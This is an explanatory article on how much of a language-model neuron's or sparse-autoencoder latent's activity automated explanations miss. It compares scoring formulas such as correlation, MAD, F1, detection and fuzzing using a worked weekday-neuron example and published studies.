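# How much of a neuron's activity do explanations miss?

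## What does an explanation of a neuron predict, and what does it leave over?

A neuron explanation is a short description, often a single phrase such as "days of the week", of the inputs that activate one unit of a neural network. These explanations are part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and they let people learn what a network responds to without guessing from its outputs. In 2023, OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the older and smaller GPT-2. One reason it gave was that outputs alone may not reveal whether a model relies on biased heuristics or engages in deception.

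An explanation such as "days of the week" predicts that the neuron will be active on the names of days and inactive on everything else. Real neurons only partly match such predictions. They are more active on some fitting inputs than on others, and many are somewhat active on inputs that don't fit. The residual is the activity left after subtracting the prediction. Researchers have no agreed name for it and have measured several similar-sounding quantities, so definitions matter more here than usual.

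### Neurons, latents and dictionaries

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each neuron in a layer computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation for each token. GPT-2 XL, the version that OpenAI studied, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*).

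Many neurons are hard to describe briefly because they are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. OpenAI suggests that a neuron may instead track a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

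One response is to stop treating the neuron as the unit to explain. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, and that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Its input is the list $x$ of all the activations in a layer on one token. The first half of it, the encoder, computes

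$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

where $M$ and $b$ are numbers fixed by training and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry $c_i$ is the activation of one latent, which is the autoencoder's counterpart of a neuron. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list by adding up the latents' directions $f_i$, each in proportion to its latent's activation:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

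The full set of directions is the dictionary. In this design the rows of $M$ are the same directions that the decoder uses, while *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives a more general form with separate encoder and decoder matrices. Training adjusts the numbers to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the layer's real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the sum of the latents' activations. Minimizing it pushes most latents to zero on any given token, which is why the name includes "sparse".

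Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues write it as a multiple of the number of entries in $x$, and one of their comparisons uses a multiple of two. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a larger multiple on a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Anthropic reports that they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Training doesn't attach meanings to latents, so they need explanations just as neurons do. Cunningham and colleagues explained theirs with the procedure that OpenAI had devised for neurons.

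### How one language model explains another

Early interpretability work examined neurons one at a time, and as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts, the sheer number of them led researchers to automate the job. The standard procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It goes like this:

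1. Run the network over a large set of text excerpts, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the excerpts where it is highest. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, put the numbers at the top 20 out of 50,000. (Lee and colleagues describe 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each; nothing below depends on the difference.)
2. Give some of the top excerpts to a language model, the explainer, with the activation written beside each token. The explainer writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
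3. Give the description, and nothing else about the neuron, to another model or another copy of the same one, the simulator. For each token of some new excerpts the simulator predicts an activation.
4. Compare the predicted series with the real one. The usual score is the correlation between the two.

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes a 2023 research project that copied the procedure. GPT-4 saw five of the 20 top excerpts. The simulator then predicted activations for five other top excerpts and five random ones. Given the description "the feature activates on legal terminology" and the words "the lawyer went to the court", a simulator might predict 10 for "lawyer", 8 for "court" and 0 for the rest.

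*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes the idea behind step 3, which is that a good explanation should let a person or a model predict the neuron's activations accurately. It also warns that the explainer and simulator should be different models, because an explanation based on a misunderstood concept can still score well if the simulator makes the same mistake.

This procedure heavily favours the neuron's strongest activity. Twenty excerpts out of 50,000 are 0.04% of the text, and the explainer gets no information about the neuron from the other 99.96%. The procedure uses these excerpts because, according to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found that highly activating examples were more informative for the explainer than random ones. Neurons tend to activate rarely, so the activations in a few random excerpts may be nearly all zero.

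An explainer given only the 20 excerpts with the highest activations can miss a neuron's moderate activity entirely. If a polysemantic neuron responds somewhat more strongly to one of its topics than to the others, excerpts on that topic will fill the top 20, and the explainer will describe a neuron with one topic. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method designed for polysemantic neurons, still generates its first explanations from high-activation excerpts.

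The explainer sees zeros on the other tokens in the top excerpts, but it has little chance of seeing a near miss, meaning a token that fits its description but doesn't activate the neuron. This may be part of why descriptions are too broad. In their contributions list, Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were "overly broad".

Even the activation levels the explainer sees may add little to its explanations. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt that drops the numbers and lists the highly active tokens after each excerpt. With GPT-3.5, the weaker explainer, this prompt produced explanations that predicted activations better than those from the original prompt. With GPT-4, the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the idea that a short phrase mostly conveys where a neuron is active and very little about how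 strongly, though the experiment compared prompts and did not test that directly.

The scoring step is similarly biased. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that the score comes from ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random, which can easily miss a serious error. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction $p$ of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ when $p$ is small, so the score will almost always miss the error when the string is rare.

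Mixing top and random excerpts can also inflate an explanation's score in another way, as *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports. Some directions in the network it studied had activations that stayed high across whole excerpts full of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" scored high because it distinguished those excerpts from random ones, but it accounted for none of the variation from token to token within them.

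OpenAI wrote that an explanation scoring at least 0.8 accounts for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than accounting for most of the neuron's behaviour. For each neuron, it also published random samples from several ranges of activation and one completely random sample, according to the code documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, so anyone can examine lower activations too. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues say in *Beyond Top Activations* that existing crowdsourced human evaluations also typically cover only the highest-activating inputs.

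### The explained part and the residual

Measuring how much an explanation misses requires a definition that covers all of the neuron's activity and does not depend on which excerpts someone chose.

Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on a token drawn at random from some body of text. Let $E$ be the explanation's verdict on that token. For a plain phrase like "days of the week" there are two possible verdicts, since a token either fits or does not. The explained part is the average activation of all the tokens with the same verdict, written $\mathbb{E}[a \mid E]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average of" and the bar means "given". The residual is what is left:

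$$r = a - \mathbb{E}[a \mid E]$$

We use the group's average because it has the smallest mean squared error of any single number predicted for the whole group. A real simulator doesn't have the averages and must estimate the levels from the explanation's wording. Its estimates are usually somewhat off, so its errors normally contain the residual plus some estimation error. A simulator that grades tokens, as with the 10 for "lawyer" and the 8 for "court", sorts them into more than two groups, and the same definition applies.

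A network run twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from rounding. The residual $r$ on a token therefore comes from the text as much as the explained part does, and is not noise. The explanation does not capture whatever in the text produced $r$.

Variance, the mean squared distance from the average, measures how much the activation varies over the text. The law of total variance splits it exactly in two:

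$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid E]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid E)]$$

The left side is the total variance. The term $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid E])$ is the variance that would remain if every token had exactly the average activation of its group. It is large when fitting tokens have a much higher average than the others and are not too rare. The term $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid E)]$ is the variance within each group, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. It equals the variance of the residual. The equation has no cross term because the residual averages to zero within every group and is therefore uncorrelated with the prediction. Variance explained is $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid E])$ divided by $\mathrm{Var}(a)$.

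Suppose we record a neuron's activation on each token of a 1,000-token text. Twenty tokens are names of weekdays, and the activation is 6 on fifteen of them and 2 on the other five. Thirty are names of months, all with activation 3. The activation is 0 on the remaining 950 tokens. An explainer that saw only the 15 tokens with the highest activations would write "days of the week", which fits all 15.

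The weekday tokens average 5, so that is the explained part for a weekday. The other 980 tokens average 90/980, or about 0.09.

| Tokens | Number | Activation | Explained part | Residual | Share of total variance left in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, strong | 15 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 1.9% |
| Weekdays, weak | 5 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 5.7% |
| Months | 30 | 3 | 0.09 | +2.91 | 32.0% |
| Everything else | 950 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 1.0% |

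The average over all 1,000 tokens is 0.19 and the total variance is 0.794. The variance of the explained part is

$$0.02 \times (5 - 0.19)^2 + 0.98 \times (0.09 - 0.19)^2 \approx 0.472$$

(with unrounded averages), which is 59.5% of the total. Inside the weekday group the variance is 3, and since that group makes up 2% of the tokens it contributes 0.060, or 7.6% of the total. The group of all other tokens contributes 0.262, or 33.0%. (The three percentages add up to 100.1 because of rounding.)

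So an explanation with no errors on the strongest tokens misses about two fifths of the variance. Most of that variance comes from activity on the months, which the explanation doesn't cover. The 7.6 points come from tokens that the phrase describes correctly, because it doesn't distinguish an activation of 6 from one of 2. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the five weak weekdays contribute three times as much as the fifteen strong ones.

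Random checks would not reliably expose the problem. Five tokens drawn at random from this text include a month name about one time in seven. Real tests use excerpts of dozens of tokens, which improves the odds, but many neurons respond to secondary patterns that are far rarer than one token in thirty.

Variance explained depends on the neuron, the explanation and the text. Changing the explanation to "names of days and months", with one predicted level for all fifty tokens, raises the figure to 86.4%. Allowing separate levels for days and for months raises it to 92.4%, leaving only the difference between weekdays that activate the neuron strongly and those that activate it weakly. The explanation "days of the week" accounts for 89.1% if the months in the text are replaced with tokens on which the neuron is inactive.

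Both kinds of miss occur in real networks. Huang and colleagues examined a GPT-2 XL neuron whose explanation is "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports a latent with the explanation "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". In one string of prices, its activation was 4.9 on the dollar sign, 3.7 on the euro sign and 5.5 on the pound sign, so the strongest of the three was on a symbol the explanation doesn't cover.

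### A neuron's residual and a dictionary's reconstruction error

Sparse autoencoders have a leftover of their own, and it is easy to confuse with this one because researchers can state both as a share of variance. The reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x}$, the part of a layer's activations that the decoder fails to rebuild. It is a whole list of numbers for each token, one per entry of the layer, and nobody has to write an explanation to compute it. The residual $r$ is a single number for each token. It concerns one neuron or one latent, and it exists only relative to some explanation. (Neither has anything to do with the "residual stream", the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, although Cunningham and colleagues trained many of their autoencoders on exactly that.)

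Either leftover can be zero while the other is large. For example, a dictionary might have one latent that reproduces the invented neuron's weekday activity, including the 6s and 2s, and another that reproduces its activity on months. The reconstruction error for this neuron would then be zero. But "days of the week", now used to explain the weekday latent, would still predict 5 for every weekday name. It would account for 89.1% of the latent's variance and leave 10.9% in the residual.

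Now suppose that the dictionary is cruder, with a single latent whose activation is 5 on every weekday name and 0 elsewhere. "Days of the week" explains this latent perfectly, but the dictionary's reconstruction of the neuron is off by 1 on the strong weekdays and by 3 on the weak ones, and it leaves out the months. The activity that the explanation missed before is still missing, but it has moved from the residual to the reconstruction error, which explanation scores don't measure.

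A larger dictionary might instead have one latent for the strong weekdays and another for the weak ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Both leftovers could then disappear, provided someone can describe which weekday names belong to which latent.

Part of this trade-off comes from the training formula. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer latents active on each token, which is meant to make them easier to describe, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their dictionaries with a larger $\alpha$ reconstructed the layer's activations less accurately.

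## How is the unexplained part measured?

Most scores for a neuron explanation compare the neuron's activations on a set of inputs with the values the explanation predicts for those inputs. Computing these scores doesn't require changing anything inside the network, whereas ablation scores and causal scrubbing do, because they concern the network's output. The formulas for comparing activations with predictions differ enough that an explanation can score perfectly on one and poorly on another.

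### Six scores for one neuron

Let $c$ be 1 on tokens that fit the explanation and 0 on the rest, and let $p$ be the fraction of tokens that fit. The mean activation difference, or MAD, compares the two groups' averages:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid c=1] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid c=0]$$

Precision, recall and F1 need a yes-or-no version of the activation, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. Then

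$$\mathrm{precision} = P(\text{active} \mid c=1), \qquad \mathrm{recall} = P(c=1 \mid \text{active})$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{precision} \times \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}$$

(Some papers swap the names of precision and recall, because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. Here the explanation is the predictor.) Correlation and variance explained use the full activations:

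$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid c])}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\mathrm{MAD}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, the square root of a variance.

The table shows all six for the earlier invented neuron, which is active on 20 weekday names and 30 month names in 1,000 tokens. Any activation above zero counts as active. The two middle columns give the values for an average draw when the "days of the week" labels are damaged at random.

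| Score | "Days of the week" | Half of those labels dropped | Twenty random labels added | "Names of days and months" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Correlation | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| MAD | 4.91 | 4.86 | 2.45 | 3.80 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The explanation "days of the week" misses the neuron's activity on months. This lowers recall, since 30 of the 50 active tokens don't fit the phrase, but doesn't affect precision. It barely affects MAD, because the 30 months are in a group of 980 tokens and raise that group's average by only 0.09. Adding months to the explanation lowers MAD from 4.91 to 3.80, because the neuron responds less strongly to months than to days, so choosing between the two explanations by MAD would favor the worse one.

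F1 doesn't measure differences in activation strength. The explanation "names of days and months" has an F1 of 1.00, although 14% of the variance remains in the residual. Changing the threshold changes which errors affect F1. If only activations above 4 count as active, the months count as inactive and the five weak weekdays become false positives, so "days of the week" has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.75.

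Only correlation and variance explained are affected by all of these misses. Variance explained also includes a factor that MAD leaves out, $p(1-p)$, for how common the concept is. This matters when interpreting some published scores. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called Summarize and Score (SASC), which generates text to fit an explanation and reports how far the average activation on that text exceeds the average on unrelated text, in standard deviations. For a concept that occurs in 2% of tokens, a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to only about 2% of the variance.

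### When a squared correlation equals variance explained

Squaring a published correlation gives the share of variance explained for an explanation with two verdicts, but not always for one with more. With two verdicts, any two distinct predicted levels, such as 0 and 1 or 0 and 10, give the same correlation up to its sign, so the choice of levels doesn't affect the square.

A simulator that grades tokens is more complicated. Let $s$ be its predictions, with average $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$. The obvious measure of its success is

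$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-s)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

and multiplying out the square gives

$$R^2 = \rho^2 - \left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_a} - \rho\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_s - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)^2$$

The last two terms penalize predictions with the wrong spread and the wrong average. $R^2$ equals $\rho^2$ only when both terms are zero, which happens when the best straight-line fit of the activations to the predictions is $a = s$.

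Suppose a simulator predicts 10 for every weekday name and 0 for everything else. The squared correlation between its predictions and the neuron's activations is 0.59. But the neuron's average activation on weekday names is 5, so the predictions are far too high. The simulator's $R^2$ is −0.05, the same as that of a simulator that predicts 0 for every token.

Correlation forgives any error that a straight line can fix, but not other errors of scale. A simulator that knows about both days and months might predict 10 for days and 2 for months, where the true averages are 5 and 3. It has sorted the tokens perfectly into three groups, and the variance explained by those groups is 0.92. The squared correlation is only 0.78, because no straight line takes 10 to 5, 2 to 3 and 0 to 0. In general

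$$R^2 \;\le\; \rho^2 \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid s])}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

and the three can be far apart.

$\rho^2$ or the right-hand side is the better guide to the explanation itself, because a simulator can't learn a neuron's units from a short phrase and it seems fair not to penalize it for getting them wrong. Anyone who wants to use the simulator's raw numbers needs $R^2$. Even after the best linear rescaling, a correlation of 0.8, the threshold OpenAI used for its best explanations, leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the variance in the scored sample unexplained.

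*PSA*, an online post about the sparse autoencoder literature, warns that people use different formulas for "explained variance". It recommends computing the unexplained fraction as the variance of the residuals divided by the variance of the data, which matches $1 - R^2$. The choice of formula matters mainly when measuring whole layers.

### Two sanity checks for a score

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) introduced NeuronEval, a common framework for the scores in use. An evaluation in this framework consists of four choices: which inputs to test on, whether to compare whole inputs or smaller pieces such as tokens and pixels, where the labels $c$ come from, and which formula compares $c$ with $a$. They fitted 19 existing evaluation methods into the framework and then tested 18 formulas.

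Oikarinen and colleagues start from labels that describe a unit well and then damage them. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A usable formula should give a lower score after either change. A formula passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 more than 90% of the time in every test. They used both real units from vision and language models and simulated ideal neurons that are active exactly where the label is 1.

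| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Pass | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU), area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Fail to notice missing labels | Precision, MAD, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy |
| Fail to notice extra labels | Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Fail both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation (with either kind of sampling) |
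| Borderline | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

IoU is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either. AUC is the chance that an input that activates the neuron gets a higher prediction than one that doesn't. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. "Inverse" means the neuron and the label swap roles.

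Recall fails as a measure because adding labels can never lower it, so the explanation "any token at all" gets a perfect score. Precision also fails, because dropping labels at random doesn't change it when the remaining labels are as accurate as before.

Most of the other failures come from rarity. If an ideal neuron is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, dropping half the positive labels lowers accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and neuron agree, by $\gamma/2$. For a neuron active on one input in a thousand, that drop is 0.0005, which is too small to notice even though the explanation now misses half of the neuron's activity. F1 falls by a third however small $\gamma$ is. Latents are rarely active by design, so a score that works only for common concepts is of little use for them.

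MAD has the same problem, as the weekday neuron shows. Dropping half the "days of the week" labels leaves ten labelled tokens, which still average 5. The other ten weekdays join the unlabelled tokens, which are so numerous that their average rises only from 0.09 to 0.14. So MAD moves only from 4.91 to 4.86, while variance explained falls from 0.59 to 0.29 because $p$ has halved. Adding twenty random labels instead doubles $p$ and halves MAD. Because the formula squares MAD, variance explained also falls by half in this case.

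Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. F1 and IoU pass even though they ignore how strongly a neuron activates. Cosine similarity is the same as correlation except that it doesn't subtract the averages, which makes it fragile. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, cosine similarity's performance at picking out correct explanations collapsed, while the other formulas were unaffected. Because real explanations may not go wrong at random, the researchers also tried replacing a concept with a real broader or narrower category, such as "animal" for "dog", and got much the same passes and failures.

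The paper also compares the formulas on units whose concept is known, mostly the output neurons of classifiers, by measuring how reliably each formula ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, AUPRC 0.84 and F1 0.81, against 0.70 for MAD and 0.67 for recall. Hidden neurons may behave differently, as the paper notes, so I'd give this result less weight than the argument about rarity, which is mathematical and holds for any unit.

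One reason to use MAD despite these weaknesses is that it suits generated data. Some evaluations ask a model to produce inputs that fit an explanation, label those 1, and label an ordinary dataset 0. Some inputs in the ordinary dataset will also fit the explanation and so be mislabeled. MAD is insensitive to missing labels, so these errors don't distort it, but for the same reason it can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using generated inputs only for precision, measuring recall on existing text, and combining the two into F1.

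### Why top-and-random samples inflate scores

Correlation passes both tests when the inputs are a uniform random sample, but fails the extra-labels test when half of them are chosen because they activate the neuron most strongly. The usual simulation score uses the second kind of sample, so it fails that test.

Suppose that half of a sample is drawn repeatedly from the weekday neuron's 15 strongest tokens, and the other half is drawn at random from the whole text. Months are 3% of the text, so they are only 1.5% of the sample. Most of the sample consists of activations of 6, all on weekdays, and activations of 0, nearly all on tokens that don't fit the explanation. Almost all the variance is between those two groups, and "days of the week" separates them without error. Its squared correlation is 0.98 on the sample, compared with 0.59 on the full text. Adding twenty random labels lowers the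 sample figure only to 0.94, but lowers the full-text figure to 0.29.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same thing in simulations that computed the correlation on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. The correlation detected extra labels 93% of the time when the ideal neuron was active on one input in ten, 23% when it was active on one in a hundred, and 3% when it was active on one in a thousand.

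*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the oversampling as a way to make scores less variable with little computation, though it adds some bias. Atkinson and Feucht add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation. They say Bills and colleagues reported top-and-random scores partly to check their method on the assumption that someone will eventually solve polysemanticity. That check is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how much of the neuron's activity an explanation misses.

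Weighting the samples can also avoid the bias. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, oversamples informative inputs but weights each one by $p(x)/q(x)$, its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the sampling used. In the weekday sample above, each draw of a strong weekday would count for about 0.03 and each draw of any other token for 2, which restores the original proportions on average. The paper oversamples inputs when the activation and an inexpensive model's guess at the label both suggest a large contribution to the correlation. This matched the error of uniform sampling with about 1/30 as many labels. Sampling in proportion to the squared activation, which needs no guess at the label, was also a large improvement.

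Weighting can't make up for tokens missing from the sample, though. With 25 top tokens and 25 random ones, the chance of drawing no month is 47%.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* (2024), by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, proposes cheaper tests that treat the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. Two of them have become common:

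- **Detection.** A language model reads the explanation and some short texts, and says which texts activate the latent.
- **Fuzzing.** The texts have certain tokens marked, and the model says which texts have the marks on the tokens that really activate the latent.

EleutherAI, the research group that developed the method, describes it in a blog post. For detection, it divides a latent's activating texts into ten bands by activation strength, draws five from each, and adds twenty random texts on which the latent is inactive. The scoring model receives these texts five at a time in random order. For fuzzing, EleutherAI draws seven texts from each band and marks the activating tokens in five of them and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, has a version of the fuzzing score called *eleuther_fuzz* that puts the random marks on non-activating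 texts instead.

Drawing texts from every band improves on using only the top-activating ones, because weak activity counts as much as strong activity. The two tests also miss different errors. Detection doesn't require the model to find the right token, so an explanation that only gets the topic right can pass. Fuzzing does require this, but an explanation that identifies the token and leaves out its context can still pass. EleutherAI's example is a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" would do well on fuzzing as long as "stop" follows one of those words in the marked texts. It should do worse on detection if the inactive texts include ordinary uses of "stop".

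EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision and suggests taking them from latents with similar directions instead. It scores its detection and fuzzing tests by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and on inactive examples. This is one of the formulas that barely change when extra inputs are wrongly labelled active. For an ideal neuron active on 2% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labelled active lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.01. Fuzzing had a more basic problem in these experiments, because the scoring model "utterly fails" to recognise the wrongly marked texts. The average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the tests measure something related to simulation but can't replace it.

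Neither test registers differences in strength. Paulo and colleagues defend this on the grounds that latents are sparse, so a predictor that outputs the average nonzero activation when the latent is active, and zero otherwise, could capture most of the variance. I don't think sparsity is enough. If a latent is active on a small fraction of tokens, with average $m$ and standard deviation $d$ among its nonzero activations, the best such predictor captures about

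$$\frac{1}{1 + (d/m)^2}$$

of the variance. What matters is how much the nonzero activations vary relative to their average. When $d$ is well below $m$, the claim holds. When they are equal, a perfect on-off explanation still leaves half the variance in the residual, and detection and fuzzing would both give it full marks.

### Analysing the residual directly

A score says how much is missing without saying what. To find out, one can explain the residual in the same way as the original activation:

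1. Split the text in two. On the first half, compute the average activation of the tokens that fit the explanation, and of those that don't.
2. Subtract the relevant average from each token's activation.
3. List the tokens with the largest positive and the largest negative residuals, keeping fitting and non-fitting tokens apart.
4. Describe what the tokens in each list have in common, and add the descriptions to the explanation.
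5. On the second half, compare the variance explained by the old and the new explanation, using the averages from the first half.

For the weekday neuron, step 3 produces two lists, one of the months and one of the five weak weekdays. Adding "names of months" with its own level accounts for the first list. An explainer would then look for something in the context of the weak weekdays that distinguishes them from the strong ones.

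Step 3 keeps the lists separate because a very strong activation on a token that fits the explanation also has a large positive residual. In a single list, those tokens could crowd out the weaker activity that the explanation doesn't cover, and the explainer would again be reading top-activating inputs. It also helps to count how many tokens share a pattern. In the example, the five weak weekdays have the largest residuals, but the months account for far more of the variance.

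Step 5 needs new text because splitting tokens into more groups can never lower the variance explained on the text that supplied the averages, so an explainer that tries enough descriptions will always find one that seems to help. Even a gain on held-out text shows only that the description works for that kind of text. Bills and colleagues caution that a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could do very poorly on other kinds of text.

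Bills and colleagues used a similar procedure to revise explanations. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, recorded the neuron's activations on them, and had the explanation revised to fit the results, which raised scores. But a model inventing counterexamples to "days of the week" will probably write unusual sentences about weekdays rather than try "March". Residuals come from the neuron's activations, so they can reveal activity that nobody thought to look for.

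### Overlapping explanations, and a comparison with neuroscience

In step 5, fitting the new description to the residual alone can understate what it adds if it overlaps with the old one. Suppose the explainer had written "names of days and months" for the residual, instead of "names of months". The weekdays have an average residual of zero, so including them weakens the fit, and the phrase recovers only 20% of the original variance. Fitting both phrases to the activation together uses the same information but recovers 33% more than "days of the week" did by itself.

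Neuroscientists have to deal with the same problem when they predict brain activity from several descriptions of a stimulus, such as what a text means and what it looks like. Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, compare two solutions. Variance partitioning fits each set of features separately and then both together:

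$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_1 + R^2_2 - R^2_{1,2}, \qquad R^2_{\text{unique to }1} = R^2_1 - R^2_{\text{shared}}$$

Of the two phrases above, "days of the week" alone explains 0.59 of the variance and "names of days and months" alone explains 0.86. Together they explain 0.92, so 0.53 is shared, 0.06 is unique to the first phrase and 0.33 is unique to the second. The gain in step 5, computed with a joint fit, is the unique variance of the new description.

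The residual method predicts one set of features from the other, subtracts that prediction from the actual features, and uses what remains to predict the brain response. The recorded response itself is left unchanged. In simulations, Schultheiß and colleagues found that variance partitioning slightly overestimated the unique variance and that the residual method tended to underestimate it. They also tried both methods on brain scans of people reading stories, where features for word meaning had appeared to predict activity in the visual cortex. This effect is probably spurious, since the meaning of a text is correlated with its appearance on the screen. Both methods removed most of the effect when the competing features were letter counts. When the competing features were measures of visual motion, variance partitioning removed more of it. The residual method did worst with ridge regression,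 which shrinks the fitted coefficients and so leaves some of the shared information in place. For neuron explanations, these results favour refitting the old and new descriptions together over explaining the leftovers in isolation.

Brain recordings also contain noise that network activations don't. A biological neuron responds differently each time it gets the same stimulus, and Pospisil (2021), in *The estimation and explanation of tuning curves in intermediate visual areas*, develops corrections for the way this trial-to-trial variability distorts the correlation between a neuron and a noiseless model. If the true responses to different stimuli have variance $v$, and each recording adds noise with variance $w$, then after averaging $n$ repeats even a perfect model explains only

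$$\frac{v}{v + w/n}$$

of the measured variance. With $v = w$ and four repeats, that is 80%. A neuroscientist who finds 20% unexplained may therefore have nothing left to explain. In a network the input fixes the activation, so the ceiling is 100%, and an unexplained 20% always reflects something that the explanation leaves out or that the measurement got wrong.

Measurement errors can be large because the labels are noisy, even though the activations are not. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers mislabel about 13% of inputs. At that rate, a single rater labeling the weekday text would correctly mark about 17 tokens as weekdays and wrongly mark about 127 others, and the variance explained by "days of the week" would appear to be 0.05 instead of 0.59. A majority vote of three independent raters would raise it only to 0.16. The researchers instead combine the ratings using Bayes'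 rule, assuming that most concepts are rare, so a single "yes" counts for little. This reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings.

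## How much do explanations miss when they are tested?

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 study that "the vast majority" of its explanations scored poorly at predicting neurons' activity. It found over 1,000 neurons out of 307,200 with a score of at least 0.8. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147, measured as the correlation between simulated and real activations on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts.

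A correlation of 0.147 corresponds to about 2% of the variance in the sample. The average share for the layer must be higher, because squaring gives extra weight to the few neurons that score well. But testing on a mix of top and random excerpts usually raises an explanation's score, so the share on ordinary text may well be lower.

These scores could be low because GPT-4 explained the neurons badly or because the neurons have no good short explanation. Larger explainer models raised the scores, but slowly, and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Explaining directions instead of single neurons helped much more. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in layer 10, then alternated between having GPT-4 explain each direction and adjusting the direction to raise the correlation between its activations and the simulator's predictions. Ordinary gradient methods work for the adjustment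 because the correlation is a differentiable function of the direction when the predictions are fixed.

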